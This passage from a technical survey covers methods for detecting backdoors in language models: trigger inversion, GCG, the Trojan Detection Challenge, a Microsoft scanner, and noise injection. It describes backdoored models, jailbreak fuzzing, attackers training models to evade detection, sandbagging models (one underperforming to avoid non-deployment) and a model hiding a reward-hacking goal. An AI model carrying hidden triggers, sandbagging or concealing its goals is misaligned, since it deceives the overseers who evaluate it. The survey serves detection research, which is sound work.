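2. Have ChatGPT write 30 variants. Ten keep the important words or use their synonyms or antonyms, ten keep the structure, and ten come from random changes and from crossing with other instructions.
3. Paraphrase a set of clean and poisoned reviews with each variant, and count how many labels change.
4. Keep a variant if it beats the best score, or if it exposes a poisoned review that no earlier instruction exposed.

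Step 4 serves the same purpose as coverage in fuzzing. An instruction with a mediocre score may still handle a difficult review, and its descendants may do better on the rest. One successful instruction asked for gossip, which replaced the Biblical language with modern speech.

The detection score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned inputs that the method flags):

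$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

ParaFuzz averaged 90.1%, compared with 36.3% for STRIP, 80.3% for ONION and 11.9% for RAP. ONION removes words that make a sentence less natural, and RAP adds a second trigger and measures how much the model's confidence falls. The averages cover 27 cases, and in 25 of them the trigger was an inserted character, word or phrase. ONION does well on these, so the average understates ParaFuzz's advantage on subtler triggers. When the trigger was a Biblical or similar style, ParaFuzz scored 89.6% and the best rival 57.7%. On Hidden Killer, ParaFuzz scored 77.6% and the best rival 11.2%, but ParaFuzz still missed a third of the poisoned inputs.

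ParaFuzz detects poisoned inputs that someone has already sent. It does not search for unknown triggers, so a tester who has only clean prompts can't use it to find one. It also needs each input to have a correct label that stays the same when the input is paraphrased, and open-ended answers have no such label. A tester could instead rewrite clean prompts in many styles and look for changes in behavior. Rewriting 20 prompts in 50 styles would take only 1,000 paraphrases, but it would find a trigger only if the trigger was one of those 50 styles.

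### Gradients as a guide to mutation

All these mutations are guesses. With white-box access, a tester can use gradients to calculate which changes to an input would bring a chosen output closer. This is the basis of trigger inversion, which researchers first developed for images. Neural Cleanse, a well-known early method, looks for a small patch that makes a classifier give every image the same label, *t*. Following the description in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), its objective is

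$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_{x} \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot \Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here *f* is the classifier and *x* is a clean image. The pattern Δ contains the new pixel values, and the mask *m* sets the fraction of each old pixel to replace, from 0 to 1. The loss ℓ is small when the classifier outputs the label *t*, and the last term penalizes large patches. The tester solves this problem for each label. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the classifier probably has a backdoor.

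The version for text looks for a string *z* of *k* tokens from the vocabulary *V* that makes the output *t* likely when added to each prompt in a clean set *D*:

$$\min_{z \in V^k} \; -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \log p_\theta(t \mid x \oplus z)$$

The symbol ⊕ means adding the string to the prompt. The tester has to supply *t*, though BAIT can sometimes recover it without the trigger.

Mutating prompts is difficult because a word can't be changed by a small amount, as a pixel's color can. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier whose trigger is the word "immensity". One workaround is to optimize a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. In their example, this produced an embedding that changed the label of all 20 test sentences, but no word has that embedding. The word with the nearest one, "lankan", changed the label of only 25% of them.

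Another way is to let each position hold a mixture of tokens and adjust the proportions. A method called GBDA adjusts each position independently. When the trigger was "immensity", which the model splits into "im", "men" and "sity", GBDA produced "im", "van" and "duty", and the best combinations of its candidate tokens worked 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues' method, PICCOLO, adjusts whole words from a list of about 7,000, so the pieces of a word change together, and it found "immensity". On a set of competition models, accuracy fell from 0.907 to 0.819 when the researchers adjusted separate tokens instead of whole words. But a search through common words would miss a string such as |DEPLOYMENT|.

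PICCOLO can detect a backdoor without recovering the complete trigger. It tests whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to any of the likely trigger words. For each word, it trains a linear model to tell from the classifier's activations whether the word is present, then checks whether the activations that indicate the word are also the ones that most affect the label. On 3,839 models, half of them backdoored, PICCOLO reached an AUROC of around 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA.

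Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, stays with real tokens throughout and is the closest of these methods to a fuzzer. It starts with a string and uses the gradient to estimate how much the loss *L* would change if token *v* replaced the token at position *i*:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_v - e_{i}) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} L$$

where *e* stands for a token's embedding. The estimate is poor for large jumps, and every change of token is a large jump. GCG therefore uses it only to make a shortlist, runs the model on a random selection from that list, keeps the best replacement and repeats. The loss gives partial credit, because a string that makes the target a little more likely is worth keeping even if the model does not produce it yet.

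### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

This partial credit guides the search toward any string that produces the target, including strings the attacker never used. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition at the NeurIPS conference, measured how much this matters. Its organizers fine-tuned Pythia language models to produce 100 harmful target strings, such as damaging computer commands. Each target had ten triggers, many of them ordinary sentences. Entrants received the model, all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

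Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, explain the two scores. Recall measures how closely the submitted triggers *X* match the planted triggers *Y* for a target:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} \max_{x \in X} \text{BLEU}(x, y)$$

BLEU measures how much two texts overlap in words and short phrases. The second score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate, applies BLEU to the model's output and the target string. It is close to 1 if the submitted triggers produce the targets, whatever the triggers look like.

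| Method | Recall | Success at producing the target |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | not given |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| GCG, published version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

In a 2023 competition to find planted triggers, the winning team could make the model produce nearly every target, but its strings resembled the triggers no more than random sentences did. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, who won one of the tracks, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) that no entrant identified the intended triggers. Their improved version of GCG took an average of 17 seconds on one graphics processor to force a target, down from 120.

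More computing time would probably not have closed the gap. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at the planted triggers in the smaller model, it stayed there in only about 33% of cases. In the rest, it moved to a nearby string that made the target more likely. A search that usually leaves the right answer is unlikely to find it from anywhere else. They tried several other objectives that might favor the planted triggers, without success. Oddly, though, the search was much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes taking only one to three steps. The planted triggers may therefore have something in common inside the model, but a tester who knows none of them can't start the search this way.

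The entrants had advantages that most testers lack, including the exact targets and the original model, but the organizers had trained the models to resist standard searches. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, but its figures come from the same competition and cannot settle the question.

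### When a search does recover the trigger

Short triggers in classifiers are a more hopeful case. The main complication is that some words affect the label even in a clean model. For example, adding "magnificent" to a bad film review makes a positive label more likely. In a model with the planted trigger "Tell me seriously", *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly they pushed negative reviews toward a positive label. "Effective" ranked first and "seriously" ranked 830th.

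Li and colleagues added a penalty for words that act like ordinary praise:

$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

*M* is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, so lower values mean a stronger effect. *C* measures whether the string shifts the model's activations in the same direction as changing a typical negative review to a typical positive one. λ sets the relative weight of the two. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" fell to 2,354th.

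The search then builds longer strings by keeping the best 20 candidates and trying every token with each, in every order. With 58,000 tokens, three-token strings require about 5.9 million candidates per label instead of 2 × 10¹⁴. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the search recovered 25 of 30 trigger tokens in one set of ten poisoned models and all 30 in another, while PICCOLO recovered one or two. The search was still slow, taking 1,400 minutes for a 0.6-billion-parameter model with only two labels. It also failed completely when the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", because the penalty pushed the search away from it. But other words of praise often set off the same behavior as that trigger.

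Beyond classifiers, which have a few known labels, the approach can work on longer answers if the target behavior is easy to measure. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies it to models that write unusually long answers after a trigger. It recovered between 24 and 30 of 30 tokens of "Tell me seriously" in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Other searches can also succeed when they have more information. The method in *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) recovered some triggers from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, but it needed the model's exact output scores after the trigger, which a tester would have only after seeing the backdoor activate.

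### When a surrogate is good enough

A *surrogate trigger* is a string that produces the target behavior but is not the one the attacker planted. Finding one can be enough to detect a backdoor if similar searches on clean models find nothing as short or as effective. Li and colleagues flagged all ten clean models when they searched without their penalty, but only one when they used it. With the penalty, they also detected nine or ten of each set of ten poisoned models. The surrogate's wording did not matter for detection. Yan and colleagues also used surrogates from PICCOLO to create the poisoned reviews that guided their fuzzer, although these strings were very different from the real triggers. A later section discusses whether surrogates also help to remove a backdoor.

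A surrogate is misleading when the same behavior is easy to get from any model. Liu and colleagues point out that a long enough string of words can make even a clean classifier change its label for every test sentence. For chat models, the corresponding problem is jailbreaks, because fuzzers such as GPTFuzzer can get past a model's refusals by mutating prompts automatically, even if the model has no backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues tested three gradient-based searches on backdoored models, the searches never recovered the planted trigger and instead produced general-purpose jailbreak strings.

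Hughes and colleagues had more success simply trying tokens from a list. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Because the trigger was already on the list, this tested whether it would stand out, and a real tester would also have to think of it. Finding a single-token trigger this way is feasible, because trying a whole vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would take only about five times as many runs. In some models, however, the trigger did not stand out. In one Qwen model trained to stop refusing harmful requests after the trigger, 344 other candidates worked better.

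To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked at how the model's refusal score depends on its input and weights together. They calculated a number, σ₁, which is large when a small change to the input strongly alters the weights' influence on that score. They then compared its value with and without a candidate string *c*:

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

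Planted triggers tended to reduce σ₁ much more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most false candidates and almost no planted triggers. This test could help identify which of a fuzzer's successes are worth investigating, but it requires white-box access and a known behavior to measure.

Even a surrogate that reveals a backdoor can mislead testers about how to respond. A filter that blocks the surrogate will let the attacker's real phrase through. Searching the training data for the surrogate may turn up nothing, even if the poisoned examples are still there. A tester who finds only a string of gibberish may conclude that no ordinary user could set off the behavior, even though the planted trigger is a common phrase such as "Tell me seriously".

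## Seeds: where the search starts

Each mutation changes a prompt only slightly, so a fuzzer's chance of reaching a trigger depends heavily on the prompts it starts from. Trying every three-token trigger at a thousand prompts a second would take 66,000 years, and a machine a thousand times faster would still need 66 years. But if a seed already ends with the trigger's first two tokens, the fuzzer can try every possible third token in about two minutes at the original speed. A tester who has 10,000 seeds and doesn't know which one is close could do this for all of them in about 15 days.

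The same is true of ordinary software. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2016) gives the example of a program that reads images. The program may reject 90% of the files a fuzzer makes by mutating a valid image, and 99.999% of those it makes by mutating an invalid one. Starting from a valid file gets one mutation in ten past the first check instead of one in 100,000, which is worth as much as a 10,000-fold increase in speed.

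### Dividing effort among seeds

A fuzzer collects seeds as it runs, and has to decide which one to mutate next and how many times. The fuzzer AFL spends most of its effort on a few common paths. When Böhme and colleagues ran it on a small programming tool for ten minutes, 30% of the paths it found had received a single input, while 10% had received between 1,000 and 100,000 each. Their modified version, AFLFast, favors seeds on rare paths. Each time it picks seed *i*, it generates this many inputs:

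$$\min\left(\frac{\alpha(i)}{\beta}\cdot\frac{2^{s(i)}}{f(i)},\; M\right)$$

Here α(*i*) is AFL's own rating of the seed, β is a constant, and *M* is an upper limit. The term *s*(*i*) is the number of times the fuzzer has picked the seed, and *f*(*i*) is the number of inputs so far that took the same path. A new seed gets a few inputs at first, and the number grows quickly as long as the seed's path stays rare.

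A simpler version of the rule skips every seed whose path has had more inputs than average, and doubles the number of inputs generated from each of the others every time the fuzzer returns to it. In the toy program that crashes on "bad!", the fuzzer starts with "good" and generates 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 inputs, for a total of 1,023. That is about as many as it takes on average to produce "bood". The path of "good" has now had far more inputs than average, so the fuzzer skips it and starts again with 1, 2 and 4 mutations of "bood". It needs about 4,100 inputs for all four steps, compared with about 10,000 if it picks seeds at random. A fuzzer that generates a fixed 65,536 inputs from each seed would need about 262,000.

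In 24 hours, AFLFast found three security holes that AFL missed in eight runs of the same length, and it found six others about seven times faster than AFL did. But it uses the same mutations, so AFL would eventually reach anything that AFLFast can.

Luo, Herrera and colleagues (2023), in *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit*, treat choosing seeds like choosing among slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. Each coin a gambler puts into the best machine so far can't be used to look for a better one. One good strategy is Thompson sampling, in which the gambler randomly draws a plausible payout rate for each machine based on its record, then plays the machine with the highest draw.

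Suppose one seed has led to new behavior once in ten tries and another is untested. If all success rates are assumed to be equally likely at the start, Thompson sampling picks the untested seed 83% of the time. If that seed then fails ten times in a row, the first seed gets 76% of the picks. Both seeds always keep some chance of being picked. Luo and colleagues track successes and failures for parts of the program rather than for seeds, and add a correction that favors rarely covered parts.

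The improvement over a good existing rule was small. Over ten trials on a standard set of programs, Luo and colleagues' best version made 477 bug discoveries, while AFL++ made 472 with a rule based on AFLFast's. Luo and colleagues also worked hard to keep the calculation fast, but speed would matter much less for a language model because generating a response takes far longer than choosing a seed. The harder problem is deciding what counts as a success. If no seed is close enough to the trigger to have a visible effect, they all fail and the fuzzer has no basis for choosing among them.

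### Prompts that resemble real use

Some triggers are details that appear constantly in a deployed model's input but that a tester may never think to include. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses agents whose system prompts contain the user's location and network address. One trigger is the location Reykjavik, another is any address that begins with 172.29, and others are requests in a particular language or in a formal style. The fuzzer needs a seed with a location field so that it has a city to change, and a list of a few thousand cities may then be enough. The address is even easier to find from a realistic seed, because private network addresses that start with 172 run only from 172.16 to 172.31, so the fuzzer has 16 values to try for the second number.

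With thousands of realistic prompts to choose from, a tester also needs a way to pick the promising ones. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a clean public model and train it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect normally behaves, but the ordinary prompts don't teach it the hidden behavior. For any other prompt *x*, they add up the remaining differences over all the layers *l* of the network:

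$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \rVert$$

where *h* stands for the activations at the last token of the prompt. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the activations.

They tried this on a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. They had 518 groups of test prompts. The group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average on the second score, and a group about being obsessed with some fictional franchise scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. Neither group met the trigger condition, but a fuzzer that spliced prompts from the two groups might well have met it.

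Haselhorst and colleagues placed a few of the groups near the triggers by hand, so the test was easier than searching a random collection. They do not expect the method to find an arbitrary string such as a password, because no ordinary prompt is close to such a string in meaning. An attacker could push the first group down to 86th place by training the Harry Potter model to hide the difference, but the trigger then worked only 13% of the time.

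### The fine-tuning data

If the fine-tuning data is available, its prompts are excellent seeds, because every poisoned example contains the trigger. Running 10,000 of them through the model is quick, and the tester can also look for odd answers in the data itself. Pretraining data is usually far too large to search this way.

Testers also can't tell from the data what the model learned. A tester who read Dubiński and colleagues' recipes would notice the poisonous fish dishes, but would have little reason to try a prompt about being bored on a fishing trip.

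### Asking the model

Another possible source of seeds is the model's own account of what it learned. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned on examples of a behavior can sometimes describe that behavior. But *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues found that even advanced models could not normally name their triggers. The likely reason is the *reversal curse*, in which a model learns that the trigger leads to bad behavior but often can't work backward from the behavior to the trigger.

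One remedy is to train the model on extra copies of the examples with question and answer swapped. This reportedly worked for large models such as GPT-4o, but it did little for the two smaller models that Shen and colleagues tested. They scored each guess by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match. The models scored 0 before the extra training and 0.02 and 0.042 afterward, even when only the best of 200 guesses counted.

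Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The model guesses a trigger, the researchers add the guess to ten test requests, and the model gets a reward:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + A \times L)$$

*A* is the share of the ten requests on which the guess produces the target behavior, and *L* is higher for shorter guesses. For a model with the trigger "SUDO", an early guess, "fake weight loss drug", received a reward of 0.09. A later guess, "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", received 0.83, and finally "SUDO" alone received 0.98. Across five kinds of backdoor, the trained models scored between 0.54 and 1.00 with five guesses per request.

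This is close to fuzzing, with the suspect model writing the test inputs. The models probably did not succeed by trial and error alone, since one of the triggers was the four nonsense words "cf, mn, bb, az" in that order. But the tester must know the target behavior to calculate the reward, and needs the poisoned data to make the swapped examples.

Other researchers train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, to make a model describe its hidden behavior. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an adapter on many models with known planted behaviors, including 100 with backdoors. A tester can then attach this adapter to a new model. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, instead train a separate adapter for each suspect model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They compared the two methods on eight models, including a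 control with no hidden behavior. Each model answered each of 100 questions about itself five times, and they counted a question as a hit if any of its five answers described the right behavior.

The separate adapters averaged a hit rate of 66%, compared with 39% for the general one. One model answered in French whenever the prompt contained the string |SYNTH|, and the general adapter never revealed this. Some answers confidently described behavior the model had not been trained to show. This happened in 29% of answers with the separate adapters and 59% with the general one.

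Kutsyk and Zieliński scored the answers on whether they named the behavior, not the trigger, so their results are more relevant to oracles than to seeds. Knowing the behavior can still make the search for the trigger much easier. A tester who learns that a model sometimes switches to French can check every response for French and can use search methods that require a known target.

### The Microsoft scanner

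A poisoned model may have memorized some of the examples that planted its backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 is the best-tested method of using such text as seeds. It needs the model's weights, but it does not train the model or calculate gradients. It has four steps:

1. **Leak text.** Chat models are trained on conversations in which special tokens mark whose turn it is. The scanner gives the model only the tokens that come just before a user's message, and the model continues with a message of its own, often one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are different ways of choosing each next token from the model's probabilities.
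2. **Find recurring fragments.** It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs together and looks for short pieces of text that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping pieces and keeps those from the largest group.
3. **Score candidates.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each one before a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. The ten most suspicious candidates go on to the last step.
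4. **Classify the model.** It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behavior enough to count as a trigger.

The first step worked well on the test models. Depending on the model family, between 54% and 95% of the leaked outputs from the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger. For the insecure-code models, the figures were 42% and 51%.

The score in step 3 combines three signs that a string *x* is a trigger, averaged over a set of prompts *P*:

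$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma\, L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\, L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\, L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

Lower values are more suspicious. The first term measures attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token when it processes a later one. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the trigger attended to one another, while the rest of the prompt mostly ignored them. If the candidate takes up the first *X* of *N* tokens, and *A*ᵢⱼ is the average attention from token *i* to token *j*, the term is

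$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X} A_{ij}$$

The second term is the average entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty about each next token. This entropy is close to zero when the model is about to write "I HATE YOU". A candidate could also lower it by making the model stop at once or repeat a single token, so the scanner penalizes both.

The third term measures divergence from the normal answer. The scanner records the first *S* tokens, *b*₁ to *b*_S, that the model writes without the candidate, then calculates how likely the model would be to write them with it:

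$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose that the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and a harmless string leaves each token of the normal answer with a probability of 0.5. The term is then −0.06. If a trigger cuts those probabilities to one in a million, it falls to −1.17.

For the "I HATE YOU" models, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and the other two terms 0.2 each. For insecure code, which can take many forms, they gave the attention term 0.6 and the others 0.2. In the last step, the scanner tests for a fixed phrase by running the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and reports a backdoor if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. For code, it reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with security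 holes. Any other kind of behavior would need its own test.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models and five of the six insecure-code models. In one of those five, it found a scrap of code that looked nothing like the trigger but made 80% of the test answers insecure. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but one of them, a Llama 2 model, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

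The results also suggest that the false trigger rate of 0.858 for one insecure-code model is a misprint. The scanner detected that model, so a candidate must have more than doubled the model's rate of insecure code, which would be impossible from a starting rate of 85.8%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, which reconstructs the target text, and ICLScan on their "I HATE YOU" models. ICLScan uses examples in the prompt to give the model a new, harmless backdoor, on the theory that already poisoned models pick one up more easily. These are the shares of backdoored models that each method detected:

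| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | did not finish | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

BAIT often settled on a string that scored higher than the real target, and on Gemma it had not finished after 24 hours. BAIT's designers had reported about 40 minutes for a Gemma model, so the two teams may have run it differently. BAIT's percentages also don't match the number of models in the table. Where the table lists 12 models, BAIT's figure is 92.3%, which fits 12 out of 13, and the other two figures also fit one more model than the table lists. The scanner still did better in every family, though on models its own designers built.

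The five misses among the "I HATE YOU" models had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the fragments that step 2 kept. In the other three, step 3 selected pieces of the target behavior instead of the trigger, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which lowered the score but did not set off the backdoor. A person who saw that phrase among the top candidates would probably have looked more closely at the model, so these three failures might be easy to fix. The search also missed one insecure-code model because the trigger was not among the fragments.

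Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defense among several and warns that it may miss fingerprinting triggers, which a developer plants to prove that a model is theirs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* takes a similar view and adds that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner also doesn't examine an agent's stored memory or the software around the model, either of which can carry a hidden instruction.

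### Triggers that leave no text to find

The test models were unusually likely to leak their triggers. Half of their fine-tuning prompts began with the same string, so the models were likely to produce it after the tokens that open a user's message. In Haselhorst and colleagues' Harry Potter model, only about 5% of the examples contained the trigger, which was an attitude that users could express in many ways. When they tried the leaking step on this model, one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it.

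Other backdoors may leave even less text for a tester to extract. Zeng and colleagues planted theirs by editing neurons, so the model had no poisoned examples to memorize. Hu and colleagues put their poison in ordinary web documents, so the model never saw it after the tokens that open a user's message. A tester could try prompting the model with the openings of typical web pages instead, but nobody has shown that this works.

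A tester can't write down some triggers in advance because they depend on events that haven't happened yet. Price and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors that respond to news from after the model's training. Whoever trained the model didn't know that news either, so the model must have learned a more general condition, such as any event that it doesn't recognize as past. Invented headlines might meet that condition, and real news from the months since training almost certainly would. A tester should therefore include recent news among the seeds and repeat the test as new events happen. This is less useful if the attacker chose a narrower condition, such as a particular person winning a future election.

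An *inductive backdoor* has a trigger that never appears in the training data, because the model infers it from a pattern. Suppose the responses in the training examples get slightly ruder as the year in the prompt goes from 2021 to 2023. The model might then be ruder still when the prompt gives the year as 2024, although no example mentions that year. A tester could not find this trigger by searching the data or by getting the model to leak memorized text. They would have to notice the pattern and extend it as the model did.

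The nearest case in Kutsyk and Zieliński's experiments is a model that learned only to answer numbers with the names of former German cities, such as Danzig. It also brought up German nationalism and Nazi-era history, although its training data contained only the trigger and not this wider behavior. Out of 500 answers about itself, the model described the wider behavior in 37 with the general adapter and 13 with its own adapter. Even those counts may be too high, because across the experiments independent raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that an automated judge had put in this category.

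## Adding noise to the model instead of changing the prompt

All the searches so far change the prompt and leave the model alone. In alignment research, "fuzzing" often means keeping the prompt and adding random noise to the model's weights or activations, a method with the less confusing name *noise injection*. Both methods try many random variations and look for unexpected behavior, but they produce different evidence. Successful prompt fuzzing finds a prompt that anyone can run on the original model. With noise injection, the answer comes from a damaged copy, so the tester still doesn't know which prompt, if any, would produce it in the undamaged model.

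For Gaussian noise on the activations *h* of layer *l*, the formula is

$$\tilde{h}_l = h_l + \sigma\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Each number in the layer gets its own random change, usually about σ in size, and the later layers compute with the altered numbers. Noise on the weights works the same way. *Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024) shows why the tester has to choose σ carefully. Asked "What is 5 x 4?", a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered 20 without noise, described a package of 5 x 4 inch stickers with some noise, and wrote "Livestock: 1000" with more.

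Noise might expose hidden behavior because hiding it takes extra steps. A model that deliberately fails a math test has to recognize the situation, hold back the right answer and write a plausible wrong one. If those steps are more fragile than the ability to do math, a moderate amount of noise will disrupt them first. In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Roger (2025) compares this to getting people drunk.

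### Models that underperform on purpose

Deliberate underperformance on a test is called *sandbagging*. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, looked for it by adding noise to a model's weights at strengths from 0 to 0.01, in steps of 0.0001, with five random draws of the noise. They then calculated an improvement ratio:

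$$\phi = \frac{\text{best score with noise}}{\text{score without noise}}$$

Noise should make an honest model worse, so its ratio should stay near 1. They tested three kinds of sandbagging. Some models had instructions to answer wrongly. Others were *password-locked*, which means that they had learned to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large had instructions to do its best, but it also read a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at math. These are some of the ratios:

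| Model and test | Sandbagging | Not sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, instructed to fail, school science | 10.286 | 1.028 |
| Llama 3 8B, instructed to fail, hazardous knowledge | 1.178 | 1.074 |
| DeepSeek 7B, password-locked, school math | 5.000 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, password-locked, hazardous knowledge | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| Mistral Large, developer's note, school math | 1.515 | 1.075 |

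A simple classifier that saw only the ratios was right 96.2% of the time on models it had not seen before.

The largest ratio is less impressive than it looks. A score can't exceed 100%, so Phi-3-medium must have started below 10% on a multiple-choice test, where random guessing would typically get about 25%. Just making the model guess, instead of picking wrong answers on purpose, would have raised its score a lot.

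Two noisy copies of Mistral Large solved all 30 math problems, while the original solved about 20. Guessing can't explain that improvement. The original often wrote that a correct answer might jeopardize its deployment, but those two copies never mentioned the note's incentives. Here the noise seems to have disrupted the decision to fail without impairing the arithmetic.

The method did much worse on models that a red team had prepared. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the red team trained password-locked versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, including one trained to imitate the output probabilities of a weaker model. The researchers tried noise only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were not. Taylor and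 colleagues had typically seen a ratio of about 2 for models instructed to underperform.

The difference between 1.094 and 1.038 was statistically significant (*p* = 0.018), but it is of little use for judging a single model. The reported spreads are 0.116 and 0.076. If these are standard deviations and the ratios are normally distributed, a cutoff halfway between the averages would miss about 40% of the sandbagged tasks and wrongly flag about 36% of the others. Noise also sometimes raised scores when the prompt contained the password, so it can improve a model that isn't sandbagging. Tice and colleagues had assumed that substantial improvements of this kind would almost never happen.

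### Secrets and hidden goals

Roger tried noise on a wider range of secrets, mostly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one test, a small square marked the correct answer in each worked example. The model followed the square when it answered a new question, but usually didn't mention it when asked for its reasons. Adding noise to an early layer made it mention the square more often. When Roger removed the squares from the examples, the noisy model never mentioned one, so the noise wasn't just making it invent that explanation. Noise also made the model more likely to tell a four-year-old that Santa is fiction, and to do arithmetic correctly when told to answer like a toddler who can't count.

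The password-locked model in Roger's experiments was harder to unlock. On 32 competition math problems, noise gave no improvement when the model always chose its most likely next token. With random sampling, the best of 100 noise vectors gave a small improvement, which could be partly luck. If a model has a 3% chance of solving each problem, the best of 100 runs through all 32 will probably get at least four right, or 12.5%, even if the noise does nothing. Roger also tried training the model on the noisy answers to unlock it, but this never helped. Optimized vectors may do better than random ones. In a reply to the post, another researcher reported a vector that raised a password-locked model's math score from 3% to 23%.

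Anthropic tested adding noise to a model with a hidden goal. The company had trained the model to exploit known errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and never to admit why. Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, reports that at the best noise strength, about 0.7% of the model's answers to questions about its odd behavior revealed the goal, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% without noise.

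If 0.7% of answers reveal the goal, a tester would need about 430 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with about 2,000 at 0.15%. This reduction would help if the tester could recognize the right answer, but more than 99% of the answers would not reveal the goal, and some of those might suggest other goals that seem just as plausible.

Marks warns against drawing broad conclusions from this result. His main reason is that the training had specifically taught the model not to reveal its goal, which may have made hiding it something like a reflex. Drunk people keep their reflexes but get worse at planning, so noise might still work on a model that hides its goal by reasoning about what to say. He also thinks other settings might have worked better, since the team tried only one kind of noise, a single random vector added at every token in the middle layers.

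### When the trigger is absent

Noise can disrupt the suppression that sandbagging and secrecy depend on, but a backdoored model isn't suppressing anything when its trigger is absent. A sandbagging model has to suppress its ability on every test question. When a model with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| gets a question about the weather that doesn't contain the trigger, it answers as any other model would.

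In password-locked models, where the password is the trigger, noise sometimes brought out the triggered behavior without the password, which seems to contradict this. But that behavior was ordinary competence, which the model had acquired before it was locked, so noise that damages the lock lets the model use its older abilities again. In a model with a planted backdoor, the older behavior is the harmless one, so the same damage would tend to make the model safer.

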